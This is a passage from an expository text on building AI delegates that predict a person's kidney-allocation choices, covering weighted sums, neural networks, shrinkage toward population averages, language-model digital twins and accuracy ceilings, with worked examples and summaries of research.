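|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained | 7 | 0.10 | +0.050 | 0.150 | +1.05 |
| Dependents | −2 | 0.60 | −0.014 | 0.586 | −1.17 |
| Years waiting | −2 | 0.20 | −0.014 | 0.186 | −0.37 |
| Total | | | | | −0.49 |

The score difference shrinks from −0.9 to about −0.49, P(A) rises to about 0.38, and the loss on this choice falls to 0.97. The model still predicts B, so its accuracy hasn't changed. This is why training uses the log loss instead of accuracy. A small change in the weights nearly always changes the log loss a little, but it usually leaves every predicted choice the same, so the accuracy doesn't show which way to adjust the weights.

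If the principal had chosen B, as the model expected, the weights would have moved in the opposite direction by about two-fifths as much. If the principal really does choose A 29 times in 100, the weights make a few large movements one way and many small ones the other, which cancel out over many such pairs. One surprising choice is weak evidence that the weights are wrong, so each step has to be small.

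The table also shows why scaling matters. The weight on life-years grew by half, while the other two hardly moved, because life-years are measured in larger numbers. Dividing the differences by the ranges from the previous section (20 life-years, 3 dependents and 8 years of waiting) gives 0.35, −0.67 and −0.25. A step size of about 0.9 then raises P(A) to the same 0.38, but mostly by changing the weight on dependents. In the original units, the weight per dependent drops from 0.60 to 0.46, and the weight per life-year rises only from 0.10 to 0.11. A weighted sum that trains for long enough usually reaches the same final weights with or without scaling, but scaling can affect the result if training stops early.

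### When to stop and where to start

Suppose the validation loss starts at 0.69, falls to 0.48 after forty passes and climbs to 0.55 by the hundredth, while the training loss keeps falling to 0.20. After the fortieth pass, the model is mostly learning the principal's slips, so the designer keeps the weights from pass forty. Because the 80 validation choices were used to pick those weights, accuracy on them would slightly overstate how well the model predicts new choices, so the test choices have to be separate.

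The loss for a weighted sum is shaped like a bowl, so training can reach the same lowest point from any start, but a neural network's loss has many hollows, some deeper than others. The network's weights can't all start at zero, because the hidden units (the bent functions between the inputs and the score) would then receive identical updates and stay identical. Sun and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect training to find the lowest point, and their mathematical results allow for it falling short.

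A designer can keep the best of several training runs or average their probabilities. But if five networks fit the validation choices equally well and give probabilities from 0.2 to 0.8 for choosing patient A in a new pair, the principal's past choices don't determine the answer, and the delegate would do better to ask the principal.

### One scoring network or a network that reads the pair

A neural network can replace the weighted sum in two ways. In the more common design, described in the first section, a single network scores each patient separately and the logistic step stays the same. In the other, the network takes all the facts about both patients at once (six inputs in the running example) and outputs P(A) directly.

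*Pairwise Learning to Rank by Neural Networks Revisited* (Köppel, Segner and colleagues, 2019) proves two useful guarantees for networks that order search results, and the scoring network has both. First, swapping the patients only changes the sign of f(A) − f(B), where f is the network's score, so a probability of 0.29 for A stays 0.29 whether A appears on the left or the right. Second, the network's preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Both guarantees hold whatever weights the network has, even before training. They also reduce the data needed for training, since each pair has to appear in only one order, and choices between A and B and between B and C provide some information about A and C.

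A network that reads the pair jointly guarantees neither consistency when the options are swapped nor transitive preferences. It might give A a probability of 0.29 when A is on the left and 0.35 when it is on the right. Averaging its answers for the two orders fixes this inconsistency but doesn't make the preferences transitive. *Ranking Structured Objects with Graph Neural Networks* (2021) describes an intermediate design that guarantees consistency under swapping and can still learn preferences that aren't transitive.

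A model that gives each patient one score cannot reproduce all the choices of the principal from the first section, who counts the criteria on which each patient is ahead. Suppose patient C would gain 15 years of life, has 1 dependent and has waited 3 years. Patient D would gain 10 years, has no dependents and has waited 7 years, while patient E would gain 5 years, has 2 dependents and has waited 5 years. C beats D on life-years and dependents, D beats E on life-years and waiting, and E beats C on dependents and waiting. These choices form a circle, so any model with one score per patient must get at least one of the three wrong.

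*Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) explains this limit by counting. Ten patients form 45 pairs, each of which could have its own probability, but ten scores contain only nine free numbers, because only the differences between scores matter. Having so few numbers to estimate also makes the scores learnable from few comparisons. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) treats the limit as a reason to model pairs directly, since human judgements can be intransitive.

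For a kidney delegate, the scoring network still seems the better default, because a delegate that prefers C to D, D to E and E to C cannot choose when all three are waiting for the same kidney. If the delegate only has to pick the best patient, the order of the patients matters more than the exact probabilities. Sun and colleagues show that an ordinary yes-or-no classifier can then replace the pairwise formula. But a delegate that should refer close calls back to the principal also needs the probabilities.

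### What the hidden units add

The first section built an "any dependents" rule from two hidden units. Engineers write the bent function max(0, z) as ReLU(z), short for rectified linear unit. For D dependents, the rule is ReLU(D) − ReLU(D − 1). With a coefficient of 1.2, it adds 1.2 to the score of anyone with dependents, while the linear model adds 0.60 for each dependent.

For two patients who differ only in their dependents, the models give these probabilities of choosing the patient who has more:

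| Dependents | Linear model | Threshold model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 against 2 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 0 against 1 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| 1 against 2 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

They agree exactly when comparing 0 dependents with 2, which is the difference between patients A and B. So the running example can't distinguish them, and neither could a survey in which every patient had either no dependents or two.

Training can find the threshold if the record includes the other pairs. Suppose the two hidden units start with coefficients of 0.6 and 0, which makes the network identical to the linear model, and the principal follows the threshold rule. On pairs with 0 against 1, the principal chooses the patient with a dependent more often than the network predicts, so training raises the first coefficient. The second unit is zero for both patients, so its coefficient doesn't change. On pairs with 1 against 2, the network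 predicts a preference that the principal doesn't have, so training lowers both coefficients. As the second coefficient falls below zero, it increasingly cancels the effect of the extra dependent, which allows the first to rise. With enough choices, they settle near 1.2 and −1.2.

The network may need many answers. Using only pairs with 1 against 2, it takes about 90 answers to tell a 65% preference from a coin toss, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Pairs that differ in several ways also help, but the same answers must then be used to estimate the principal's other criteria. A real network also has to learn where the bend is, which this example fixed in advance.

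Hidden units also produce the interactions between criteria mentioned in the first section. In a joint network, a unit can compare the two patients, for example by giving waiting time more weight when their expected life-years are nearly equal. A network that scores each patient separately can't do this, because the weight on A's waiting time would have to depend on B's expected life-years.

### Simulated dilemmas and real gambles

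*Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger, 2020) was an early attempt to apply deep learning to moral choices. Wiedeman and colleagues trained a network on dilemmas like those in the Moral Machine, an online survey in which people decided whom a driverless car with failed brakes should kill. They used simulated participants instead of the survey's real respondents. Each simulated person had 18 weights, for features such as youth, pregnancy and obeying the law, and made choices using the logistic formula above. The team generated six populations of 3,000 people, one with normally distributed weights and five with skewed ones, and kept 1,000 people from each for testing.

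Their network took both options together as 24 numbers and passed them through fully connected layers, with batch normalisation, which rescales the values between layers to keep training stable. They trained it with the log loss and an initial step size of 0.0005 on data from 25 to 2,000 people, using eight of each person's choices for training and five for validation. The main comparison was with a hierarchical Bayesian model, which combines a person's own answers with assumptions about how weights vary in the population. This model was given the true average and spread of the weights but always assumed they were normally distributed. The network outperformed it when the weights were skewed. The network's accuracy generally rose with the number of people in the training data, and it predicted choices more accurately in the skewed populations than in the normal one.

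This is a narrower success than the paper's title suggests. The simulated people all used weighted sums, so there were no thresholds or odd rules for the network to learn. Training it further on eight answers from a particular person did not significantly change its accuracy. The network had learned what members of a population tend to choose and gave the same answer on behalf of everyone, so it was not an AI delegate for any of them.

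For *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues collected real participants' choices in 9,831 problems, each offering two gambles. This was more than thirty times as many problems as in the largest earlier dataset. They trained networks on about 9,000 problems, tested them on about 1,000 others, and averaged the results of fifty runs.

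Each network made fewer assumptions than the one before. The most restricted followed expected utility theory, which multiplies the value of each prize by its probability, but learned from the data how much people value different sums of money. The next followed prospect theory and also learned how people distort probabilities. A less restricted network scored each gamble separately with no fixed formula, and an unconstrained network read both gambles together. These last two are the designs described above. Accuracy here means the share of problems in which the model favoured the same gamble as most participants.

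| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learned expected utility | 81.41% |
| Learned prospect theory | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network reading both gambles | 84.81% |

The largest improvement came from evaluating the two gambles together instead of scoring each separately, so the value people put on a gamble seems to depend on the alternative. To find the source of this gain, Peterson and colleagues built a model called the mixture of theories. It has two learned curves for the value of money and two for probabilities, and small networks that take both gambles as input set how the curves are blended. If one gamble is better in every outcome, the model skips the curves and uses a fixed choice probability. The model did almost as well as the unconstrained network with less data, and psychologists can interpret its curves.

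These figures describe majorities. When Peterson and colleagues adjusted the mixture model to individual participants, its average squared error on their new decisions was 0.058, slightly lower than the 0.063 for a standard version of prospect theory. With only as much data as earlier experiments had provided, the networks were generally less accurate than theories written by people, and the unconstrained network was especially prone to fitting noise.

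### After the gambles

Later studies have extended this approach and qualified its conclusions. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision making* (2025) covers more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 two-player games. As in the earlier work, a deep network predicted people's choices better than the leading theories, and the researchers turned it into a model that people can interpret.

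Theory has proved more useful than the gamble results might suggest. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports on a competition to predict choices between lotteries from 210 training problems. The winner was a hybrid that fed a learning algorithm the predictions of BEAST, a psychological theory in which people combine a gamble's average payoff with several kinds of mental simulation. An entry with no machine learning came a close second, and the only entry that used no behavioural theory came 16th out of 20. In the journal version, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) show that the hybrid also beats neural networks trained on extensive data, and that it carries over to unfamiliar experiments. So a good theory can help even when data are plentiful. BEAST came out of long research on gambles, though, and it isn't obvious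 what theory could do the same for choices about kidneys.

Other researchers have put the theory aside and trained neural networks to reproduce people's choices. The language model Centaur learned from 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), Oh and Gobet trained fourteen smaller models on the same data. Models with 0.6 to 1 billion adjustable numbers were enough to match Centaur, which has 70 billion, on new participants in familiar experiments. On this test, the eight models they mainly compared had average log losses between 0.509 and 0.537. On eighteen new experiments, the range was 0.788 to 1.033, and the larger models were clearly better.

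Oh and Gobet found that such models use the content of the questions and feedback. Some critics had suspected that the models mostly continue the pattern of a person's earlier answers, but when Oh and Gobet hid this content and left the earlier choices visible, the models lost 75.7% of what they had learned and did worse than chance. But only three of the fourteen models beat the best untrained model on the new experiments. Someone who wants a kidney delegate therefore can't assume that a model trained on millions of other choices will predict kidney choices well, unless its training included similar questions.

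### When a network beats a weighted sum

In *Towards machine learning for moral choice analysis in health economics*, Smeele, Chorus and colleagues (2023) reviewed 277 studies, 84 of them on machine learning for analysing choices. They conclude that machine learning usually predicts better than conventional choice models, and it can find interactions that would take an analyst a very long time to test one by one. They also give reasons to expect weighted sums to do badly on moral choices in particular. People may follow rules of thumb or regard some trade-offs as taboo, and a conventional model includes a taboo only if the analyst thinks to add it.

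There are good reasons not to apply that conclusion directly to a personal delegate. The machine-learning studies had between 1,015 and a million observations, usually from many people. A principal who answered 600 questions, which is a lot to ask, would still provide less data than the smallest study had. None of the studies was about health. Most compared machine learning with the simplest kind of choice model, so machine learning may sometimes have done better only because the simple model left out an obvious nonlinear effect or interaction.

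Cao, Nock and Davis (2026), in *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making*, examined models fitted to one person's data. They simulated people who followed five different choice rules and fitted four kinds of model, including a logistic weighted sum and a "twinned" network that processes both options with the same weights. The results for four of the rules are hard to interpret because the published formula would make the simulated people choose the left-hand option 91% of the time when both options were equally good. This would favour any model that can learn a bias towards one side.

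The remaining rule doesn't have this problem. A person who follows it compares the options on the most important criterion and ignores differences too small to notice. An additive model predicted these people best with 10 to 100 training choices, and the network did with 300. The additive model gives each criterion its own smooth curve and adds the curves up, so it can learn that further dependents count for little, but it can't learn interactions. The network's extra flexibility helped only once it had more data.

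Cao and colleagues then used real choices between energy policies by 822 people, with ten choices per person for training and six for testing. Here the network had the best fit and the additive model the worst. The network and the weighted sum most often got five or six of the six test choices right. But 642 of the 822 weighted sums gave some choice a probability of exactly 0 or 1. This is probably because each person gave only ten training answers about four criteria, so some set of weights often gets them all right. Doubling those weights lowers the training loss further, and nothing limits their growth, so even a simple model can overfit.

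The standard remedy for overfitting is to add a penalty for large weights to the loss, and networks need one at least as much as simpler models do. A network with 80 adjustable numbers, trained on 340 noisy choices, can fit a mistaken choice by learning that in a small range of cases, say, a longer life counts against a patient. If the designer is sure that the principal would never count extra life-years against anyone, they can build that into the network. Each correct assumption of this kind leaves less for the data to determine, which is also why the mixture of theories needed fewer gambles than the unconstrained network.

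A network can also help the designer improve the weighted sum, even if the network isn't used as the delegate. If it predicts validation choices better than the weighted sum does, the designer can look for the reason by changing one criterion at a time and watching the network's score. The score might jump at the first dependent and then stay flat. The designer could then replace the number of dependents with a yes-or-no input in the weighted sum, which would still have only three weights to estimate. Smeele and colleagues recommend this kind of approach, using the two methods together, partly because people need to be able to inspect models used for health decisions.

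If the two models are about equally accurate, the simpler one is usually the better choice. With 180 test choices and accuracy around 80%, chance typically shifts a model's measured accuracy by about three percentage points, so a lead of one or two points for the network is little evidence that it predicts better. Researchers have also compared simple and flexible models on kidney choices, mainly to find out which come closer to how people reason.

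## Building a delegate from few choices per person

Few people will answer 600 questions, so a practical delegate usually has to learn from 10 to 100 choices. Even a small neural network has 80 parameters to fit.

Even a single weight is hard to estimate from a few choices. If a principal's true weight on a dependent is 1.0, twenty choices between patients who differ only by one dependent give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.5. An estimate of 1.0 would be compatible with anything from 0, where dependents don't matter, to 2.

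Some tasks are easier than this suggests. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) fitted a separate network to each of 132 people, using 20 kidney choices from each. The networks had hundreds of adjustable numbers, yet on average they predicted 82.4% of each person's other 20 choices. But the patients differed only in age, dependents and drinking, and a penalty on large weights kept the networks fairly simple. The patients' details were also random, so many pairs probably had one clearly stronger candidate. Networks fitted to 20 answers would be much less accurate with the twelve criteria that the intensive-care doctors considered.

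When a person's own choices are not enough to build a delegate, the missing information can come from other people's choices, the person's stated priorities, a psychological theory, or the text a language model was trained on.

### Pulling a person's weights towards the average

A hierarchical model estimates everyone's weights together. It assumes that each person's weights come from a population with some average and spread, and it estimates both from all the answers. It then pulls each person's estimate towards the average, which statisticians call shrinkage. The pull is strong when the person has given few answers or when people's weights vary little.

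Suppose a principal's own twenty answers give a weight of 1.0 per dependent, with a variance of 0.25 (the square of the standard error). Across the population, the weight averages 0.4 and has a variance of 0.0625. The model weights each number by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. That is 4 for the principal's own estimate and 16 for the population average:

(4 × 1.0 + 16 × 0.4) / (4 + 16) = 0.52

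If the principal answers four times as many questions and the estimate stays at 1.0, its variance falls to 0.0625. Both numbers then have a precision of 16, so the result is halfway between them, at 0.70. With thousands of answers, the result would approach 1.0.

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, applied this method to the Moral Machine, the driverless-car survey from the previous section. They represented each respondent by 18 weights, for features such as being young or being a doctor. They trained the hierarchical model on each respondent's first eight answers and tested it on the other five, using groups of 4 to 128 respondents. The model became more accurate as the group grew, but a model fitted to each person separately did not, because it didn't use other people's answers. The hierarchical model can also use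 links between weights, so that an answer about infants provides evidence about how the person values pregnant women.

Kim and colleagues also suggest using response times to learn more from each answer. Respondents took longer over dilemmas where the model gave the two options similar scores, so a quick answer may indicate a large difference between the scores.

Pooling works only if there is enough data to learn what the population is like. *Simulation-Based Empirical Bayes* (2026) tested it on people who each made 16 choices between digital cameras. Fitting each person separately worked poorly with only their first few choices. Learning the population's average and spread helped, but only once there were enough choices per person to estimate how strongly to pull each person's estimate toward the average.

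### Who loses from shrinkage

In the example above, shrinkage cuts the average squared error of the estimates from 0.25 to 0.05. It increases the expected error only for people whose weights are far from the average, about 1 person in 70 if the population's weights follow a bell curve.

Those people can end up with a delegate that makes the wrong choices. For example, a principal might have a true weight of 1.2 per dependent and 0.10 per life-year. After twenty answers, the model will on average estimate the weight per dependent at 0.56. If one patient would gain 8 more years of life and the other has one more dependent, the principal favours the patient with more dependents, by 1.2 to 0.8, but a delegate with that estimate favours the other patient, by 0.8 to 0.56.

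The model can also misrepresent a less extreme principal, such as someone who believes that dependents should never count. Their true weight is 0, but the model will on average give them 0.32. A separate fit to their own twenty answers would usually have a larger error, but it could be in either direction. The model's error is nearly always upward, so when two patients are otherwise equal, the delegate will nearly always choose the one with more dependents, even though this person objects to that.

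The assumption of a bell curve can also be wrong. If half the population has a weight of 0.15 and the other half 0.65, the average is still 0.4 and the variance still 0.0625, but the model pulls everyone's estimate towards 0.4, a weight that nobody has. Even so, in simulations by Wiedeman and colleagues with eight answers per person, a hierarchical model that wrongly assumed a bell curve predicted better than fitting each person separately in every population.

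Data on real kidney-allocation choices give a reason not to pool people's choices too much. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) compared models of individuals with models of groups, using choices collected over two weeks, and the individual models were clearly more accurate in both datasets. This result counts mainly against giving everyone the group's answer, since a hierarchical model keeps separate weights for each person. It would also make sense to find principals whose choices the hierarchical model predicts badly and ask them more questions.

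### Giving the network the person's own weights

Another way to share data is to train one network on many people's choices and include facts about the chooser among its inputs, which could be the person's stated criteria weights. The network would then receive descriptions of patients A and B along with the principal's weights, and output the probability that the principal would choose A.

The table shows how this could work for two principals, Maria and Jonas, who face the same two patients. It assumes that the network has learned only to multiply each stated weight by the difference between the patients. Maria's weights come from the first section.

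| Criterion | A − B | Maria's weight | Maria's total | Jonas's weight | Jonas's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained | 7 | 0.10 | +0.7 | 0.20 | +1.4 |
| Dependents | −2 | 0.60 | −1.2 | 0.30 | −0.6 |
| Years waiting | −2 | 0.20 | −0.4 | 0.10 | −0.2 |
| Score difference | | | −0.9 | | +0.6 |
| P(A) | | | 0.29 | | 0.65 |

The delegate would choose B for Maria and A for Jonas without having seen a single choice from either of them.

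Unlike this multiplication, a network trained on many people's stated weights and choices could learn to correct for people's tendency to overstate how much minor facts matter to them, which the section on criteria explained. But it could not tell that one particular person has misjudged their own priorities. If Maria says 0.10 per dependent but acts on 0.60, the delegate calculates a score difference of +0.1 instead of −0.9 and picks A. The mistake affects every pair in which the patients have different numbers of dependents, and more choices from other people won't remove it.

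This exact design seems untested. The nearest precedent is *Deep Learning for the Estimation of Heterogeneous Parameters in Discrete Choice Models* (2024), in which a network converts a consumer's characteristics into choice weights. An ordinary choice model then applies those weights to the options, so an analyst can still read the weights. Giving the network a person's stated weights instead of their characteristics would be a small change.

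A safer version would combine stated weights with choices. The principal's stated weight could replace the population average in the shrinkage formula, with a variance that reflects how far people's choices usually depart from what they say. The estimate for the person who thinks dependents should never count would then shrink towards 0 instead of 0.4. Enough choices that clearly contradicted the stated weight would still outweigh it.

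### Learning a vector for each person

The facts about a person can also be numbers that the model learns from choices. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) does this for people who compare chatbot replies. A network shared across people turns each reply into a list of features. Each person has a vector with one weight per feature, and a reply's score for that person is the weighted sum of its features. For a new person, the network stays fixed and only the vector has to be learned, which is ordinary logistic regression.

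The shared network could learn from everyone's kidney choices that the first dependent matters more than the second, so a new principal's answers would only have to show how much that pattern matters to them. In the previous section's example, detecting the pattern in one person took about 90 well-chosen answers.

Barreto and colleagues tested the method on 500 simulated users, each of whom liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length. With 10 comparisons from a new user, the model predicted about 70% of that user's preferences, and it adapted well with 30. Models that trained more layers for each user did poorly, probably because 10 comparisons were too few to determine so many numbers. The simulated users suited the method because their preferences were weighted sums of shared features. In tests that used models of real groups' preferences as the users, the method matched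 or beat the alternatives in most cases.

A survey should record which answers belong to the same person, because in the experiments, fitting personal weights brought almost no benefit when the features came from a model that ignored who had given which answer. Barreto and colleagues also prove a limit on the error, which suggests that for a fixed total number of answers, collecting answers from more people is better than collecting more answers from each person. With too few people, some error can remain however many questions each person answers.

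Other methods find the new person's vector differently, and some of them may again disadvantage people with unusual views. *LoRe* (2025) describes each new person as a blend of a few shared scoring functions, with non-negative shares that add up to 1. No vector is accurate for a person whose views don't match any such blend. *CoPL* (2025) averages the vectors of earlier users who gave similar answers instead of fitting a new one, which works badly if no earlier user answered similarly. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses logistic regression but picks the comparisons the model is least certain about. This reduces the number of questions needed but carries the risks of active learning described earlier.

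### Starting from a psychological theory

If a good theory of the choices exists, a network can be trained on the theory's predictions before it is trained on people's choices. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, did this with BEAST, the theory of gambling choices from the previous section. They generated about 100,000 gambling problems, used BEAST to predict what share of people would choose each gamble, and trained a network to reproduce these predictions. They then continued training on a small set of real choices, with a step size of only 0.000001 to preserve what the network had learned from BEAST. Keeping the network close to the theory has much the same effect as the pull towards the average in a hierarchical model.

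The table gives results for a 2015 prediction competition with 90 problems, 30 of them for testing. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error, in percentage points.

| Model | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Network trained only on the real choices | 27 |
| BEAST | 10 |
| Best earlier combination of BEAST and machine learning | 8 |
| Network trained on BEAST, then on the real choices | 7 |

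Bourgin and colleagues then collected more than 240,000 choices on about 13,000 problems to see how the advantage depends on the amount of data. With 1% of the training data, or about 100 problems, the typical error was 13 points with the theory and 20 without it. With all the training data, the error was 9.7 points either way.

These networks predicted what share of a group would choose each gamble, not what a particular person would choose. Kidney choices have no equivalent of BEAST, so the designer of a kidney delegate could simulate principals who follow weighted sums, thresholds and simple counting rules. The designer could train a network on their choices and then fine-tune it on a real person's answers. The network would start with sensible predictions, but if that person followed some other rule, twenty answers might not be enough to correct those predictions.

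### Language models fine-tuned on a person's choices

The methods so far need the designer to turn each case into a list of numbers, but a language model can read the case as text. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Proxy Agents Disagree, Do Humans Mirror?*, built personal agents from BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018. They set aside 120 of 600 everyday moral dilemmas for testing. Each of 200 participants answered yes or no to 300 dilemmas, including 60 of the test dilemmas and 10 attention checks with obvious answers.

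The team trained a group model on answers from 120 participants. They then made a copy for each person and trained it further on about 200 of that person's answers, mixed with some of the group's.

The group model correctly predicted 59.5% of the group's answers, where guessing would get 50%. The personal models correctly predicted 63.4% of individuals' own answers, compared with 60.2% for the group model. This is a small gain from 200 answers, and a figure caption in the paper gives the average gain as 2 points. The personal models did slightly worse than the group model on dilemmas where most people agreed, and better where people were most divided.

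The two tests differ in many ways, but the overlap between the kidney questions may partly explain the contrast with the 82.4% for kidneys. Every kidney question varied the same three facts, so each answer helped predict the others. A person's answer to a dilemma about a friend's secret is little help in predicting their answer to a dilemma at work.

Deng and colleagues then used the agents to choose dilemmas for pairs of participants. They selected dilemmas on which the two people's agents gave different answers, then asked both people to answer them. The participants disagreed on 43% of these dilemmas, compared with 37% of dilemmas selected with a model that had no personal training. When they disagreed, each person took the side their agent had predicted 77% of the time, up from 48%.

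The 77% is good evidence that the agents had learned something about individuals. But both people answered as predicted on only about a third of the selected dilemmas (0.43 × 0.77), so at least one agent was wrong on each of the rest. The experiment changed which dilemmas people saw. It doesn't show that anyone changed their mind about a dilemma, although Deng and colleagues describe the result as manipulation of human choices. Someone who controls which questions a group discusses could use such agents to make the group look more divided than it is. Questions that divide the agents should also help a designer tell principals apart.

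### Language models that are shown a person's choices

A designer can also leave the language model unchanged and put the person's choices in its prompt. In the lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang, two well-selected past choices worked as well as a written prompt. Kidney choices have been harder to predict this way. Dickerson and colleagues gave eight language models the same 20 choices they had used to train the small networks. The language models predicted between 51% and 64% of the remaining choices, and several did worse with the examples than without them. A simple decision tree predicted 76.6%. The 20 choices therefore contained information that the language models failed to use, though these models were from 2024 and 2025 and newer ones may do better.

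The largest tests of this approach involve "digital twins", language models that receive a long record of a person's survey answers and then answer new questions as that person would. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) introduced a public dataset in which more than 2,000 people each answered over 500 questions. Its twins were 71.7% accurate, or 88% as accurate as people were when they answered the same questions again.

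That is less impressive when compared with simpler predictions. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. They measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's, so an answer one step off on a seven-point scale scored 83%. They also measured the correlation across people on each question, which shows whether the twin predicts who will give higher answers than others.

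| What the language model received | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The person's full record | 74.8% | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 62.9% | 0.00 |

Hundreds of answers from a person added just over one point of accuracy. They did improve the correlation, but 0.20 is still low.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) tested an even simpler method, which predicts each person's answer to a question by averaging other people's answers to it. This method used no information about the person, yet it was more accurate than the language model in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The average has an advantage because it uses other people's answers to the same question, while a twin is supposed to handle questions nobody has answered. Still, the result shows that high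 accuracy proves little about a personal delegate. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about predicting personality from people's writing, where many models' predictions stayed close to the population average.

The twins do contain some personal information. When Ahn and colleagues assigned each twin's predictions to a different person, the small correlation between the predictions and how people departed from the average almost vanished. On the 19 studies, the newer models GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were worse than GPT-4.1 at predicting how individuals differ from the average. After fine-tuning, two models also captured less of what was distinctive about people's answers to particular questions.

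Ahn and colleagues got better predictions from the same records with ridge regression, a standard statistical method that uses a weighted sum with a penalty on large weights. They trained it on other people's records and answers to the target question. In the 19 studies, it explained 9.0% of the variation in how people departed from the average, compared with 4.4% for the language model. On *Twin-2K-500*, the figures were 15.4% and 5.3%. Unlike the language model, the regression learned from other people's answers, but the designer of a kidney delegate could easily collect such answers.

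The content of a person's record seems to matter more than its length. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) replaced the full survey transcript with evidence selected for each kind of question, and the share of answers a small GPT-5.4 model predicted exactly rose from 57% to 62%. According to figures in *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), twins built from long interviews predicted people's general social attitudes 83% as accurately as people reproduced their own answers, compared with 74% for twins built from demographic facts alone. The interview-based twins reached only 66% in economic games, where people have to make choices.

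Ahn and colleagues found that a person's earlier answer to the same question captured 58% of the stable, question-specific differences between people, while the language model, given the rest of the person's record, captured about 10%. A kidney delegate will rarely have to choose between exactly the same two patients twice, but new pairs can differ on the same few criteria. Someone with half an hour to train a delegate should therefore probably use it to make more kidney choices rather than fill in a personality questionnaire.

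## Testing whether the delegate matches the person

The designer tests the delegate on the choices kept out of training, which in the earlier example were 180 of a principal's 600 kidney choices. Suppose the delegate predicts 153 of them correctly, or 85%. To interpret that figure, the designer needs to know how well simpler methods do on the same questions and the best any method could do.

### What to compare the delegate with

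The first baseline the delegate should beat is the majority answer, which predicts that the principal will choose whichever patient most other people choose. If each person saw different pairs of patients, the predictions of a model fitted to everyone's pooled choices can serve as the baseline instead.

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had a language model answer 150 questions from a long-running American survey as each of 1,052 adults would. Given only a person's demographic details, the model matched 60.4% of their answers. Predicting the most common answer for everyone matched 59.3%, so the details added almost nothing. With a two-hour interview and the person's other survey answers, the model reached 72.8%. But in games played for real money, even with this richer information, it did no better than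 predicting the average choice for everyone.

A stranger's model is the same kind of model as the delegate, but trained on another participant's choices. The designer tests many strangers' models on the principal's questions and averages the results. If they do as well as the delegate, the principal's own choices have contributed nothing. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that matching a group is not enough, because simulated answers can reproduce the group's average and spread exactly and would still do so if someone shuffled them among its members. They found that digital twins often reproduced average effects but gave little information about who differed from the average.

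The weighted sum shows whether a neural network's extra flexibility is useful. The principal's repeat agreement, which is how often they give the same answer when asked again, sets an upper limit. The results for one principal might look like this:

| Predictor | Correct out of 180 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers' models, on average | 131 | 73% |
| Majority answer | 137 | 76% |
| Weighted sum | 149 | 83% |
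| Neural network (the delegate) | 153 | 85% |
| Best that any model could expect | 162 | 90% |

The delegate gets 16 more questions right than the majority answer, out of a possible 25. Its lead over the weighted sum is much less convincing. Suppose the two models make different predictions on 20 questions, with the delegate right on 12 and the weighted sum right on 8. Twenty coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about half the time. The delegate would have to be right on 15 of the 20 to meet the usual 5% significance threshold.

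### How accurate any delegate could be

The last row of the table comes from the principal's own inconsistency. Suppose the principal has a fixed preference about every pair but slips and chooses the other option 10% of the time, independently each time. If the designer asks the same question twice, the principal gives the preferred answer both times with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and slips both times with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Repeat agreement is therefore 0.82. A delegate that knew every preference would still be wrong whenever the principal slipped, so its expected accuracy would be 90% at most.

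The ceiling is higher than the repeat agreement because either of the principal's two answers may be a slip, while this ideal delegate never slips. If r is the repeat agreement, the ceiling is

(1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

With r = 0.82, this gives 0.90, and with r = 0.70, it gives 0.82.

Researchers often divide a model's accuracy by repeat agreement instead. *Twin-2K-500* reports that people matched their own earlier answers with 81.7% accuracy. Dividing its twins' 71.7% accuracy by that figure gives the 88% mentioned earlier. On this scale, a perfect delegate for the principal above would score 110%, so a model can score 100% without having captured everything it could.

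The formula assumes two options and the same slip rate on every question. When slip rates vary, it slightly overestimates the ceiling. If the principal never slips on half the questions and slips 20% of the time on the rest, the true ceiling is 90%, but the formula gives 91%. Memory can cause a larger error, since a principal who remembers and repeats an earlier answer will look more consistent than they are.

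### How many test questions are enough

Suppose a delegate gets 27 of 30 test questions right, or 90%. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 30), or about 0.055. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 11 points, for a range of 79% to 101%, but accuracy can't exceed 100%. Wilson's formula, which works better for small samples, gives 74% to 97%. With 180 questions, the simple margin falls to 4.4 points, and reducing it to 3 takes nearly 400 questions.

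The ceiling also has a margin of error. If the principal answers 30 questions twice and gives the same answer to 82% of them, the true repeat agreement could plausibly be between 68% and 96%, which would put the ceiling between 80% and 98%. With so few repeated questions, a designer can't tell whether a delegate that scores 85% has room to improve.

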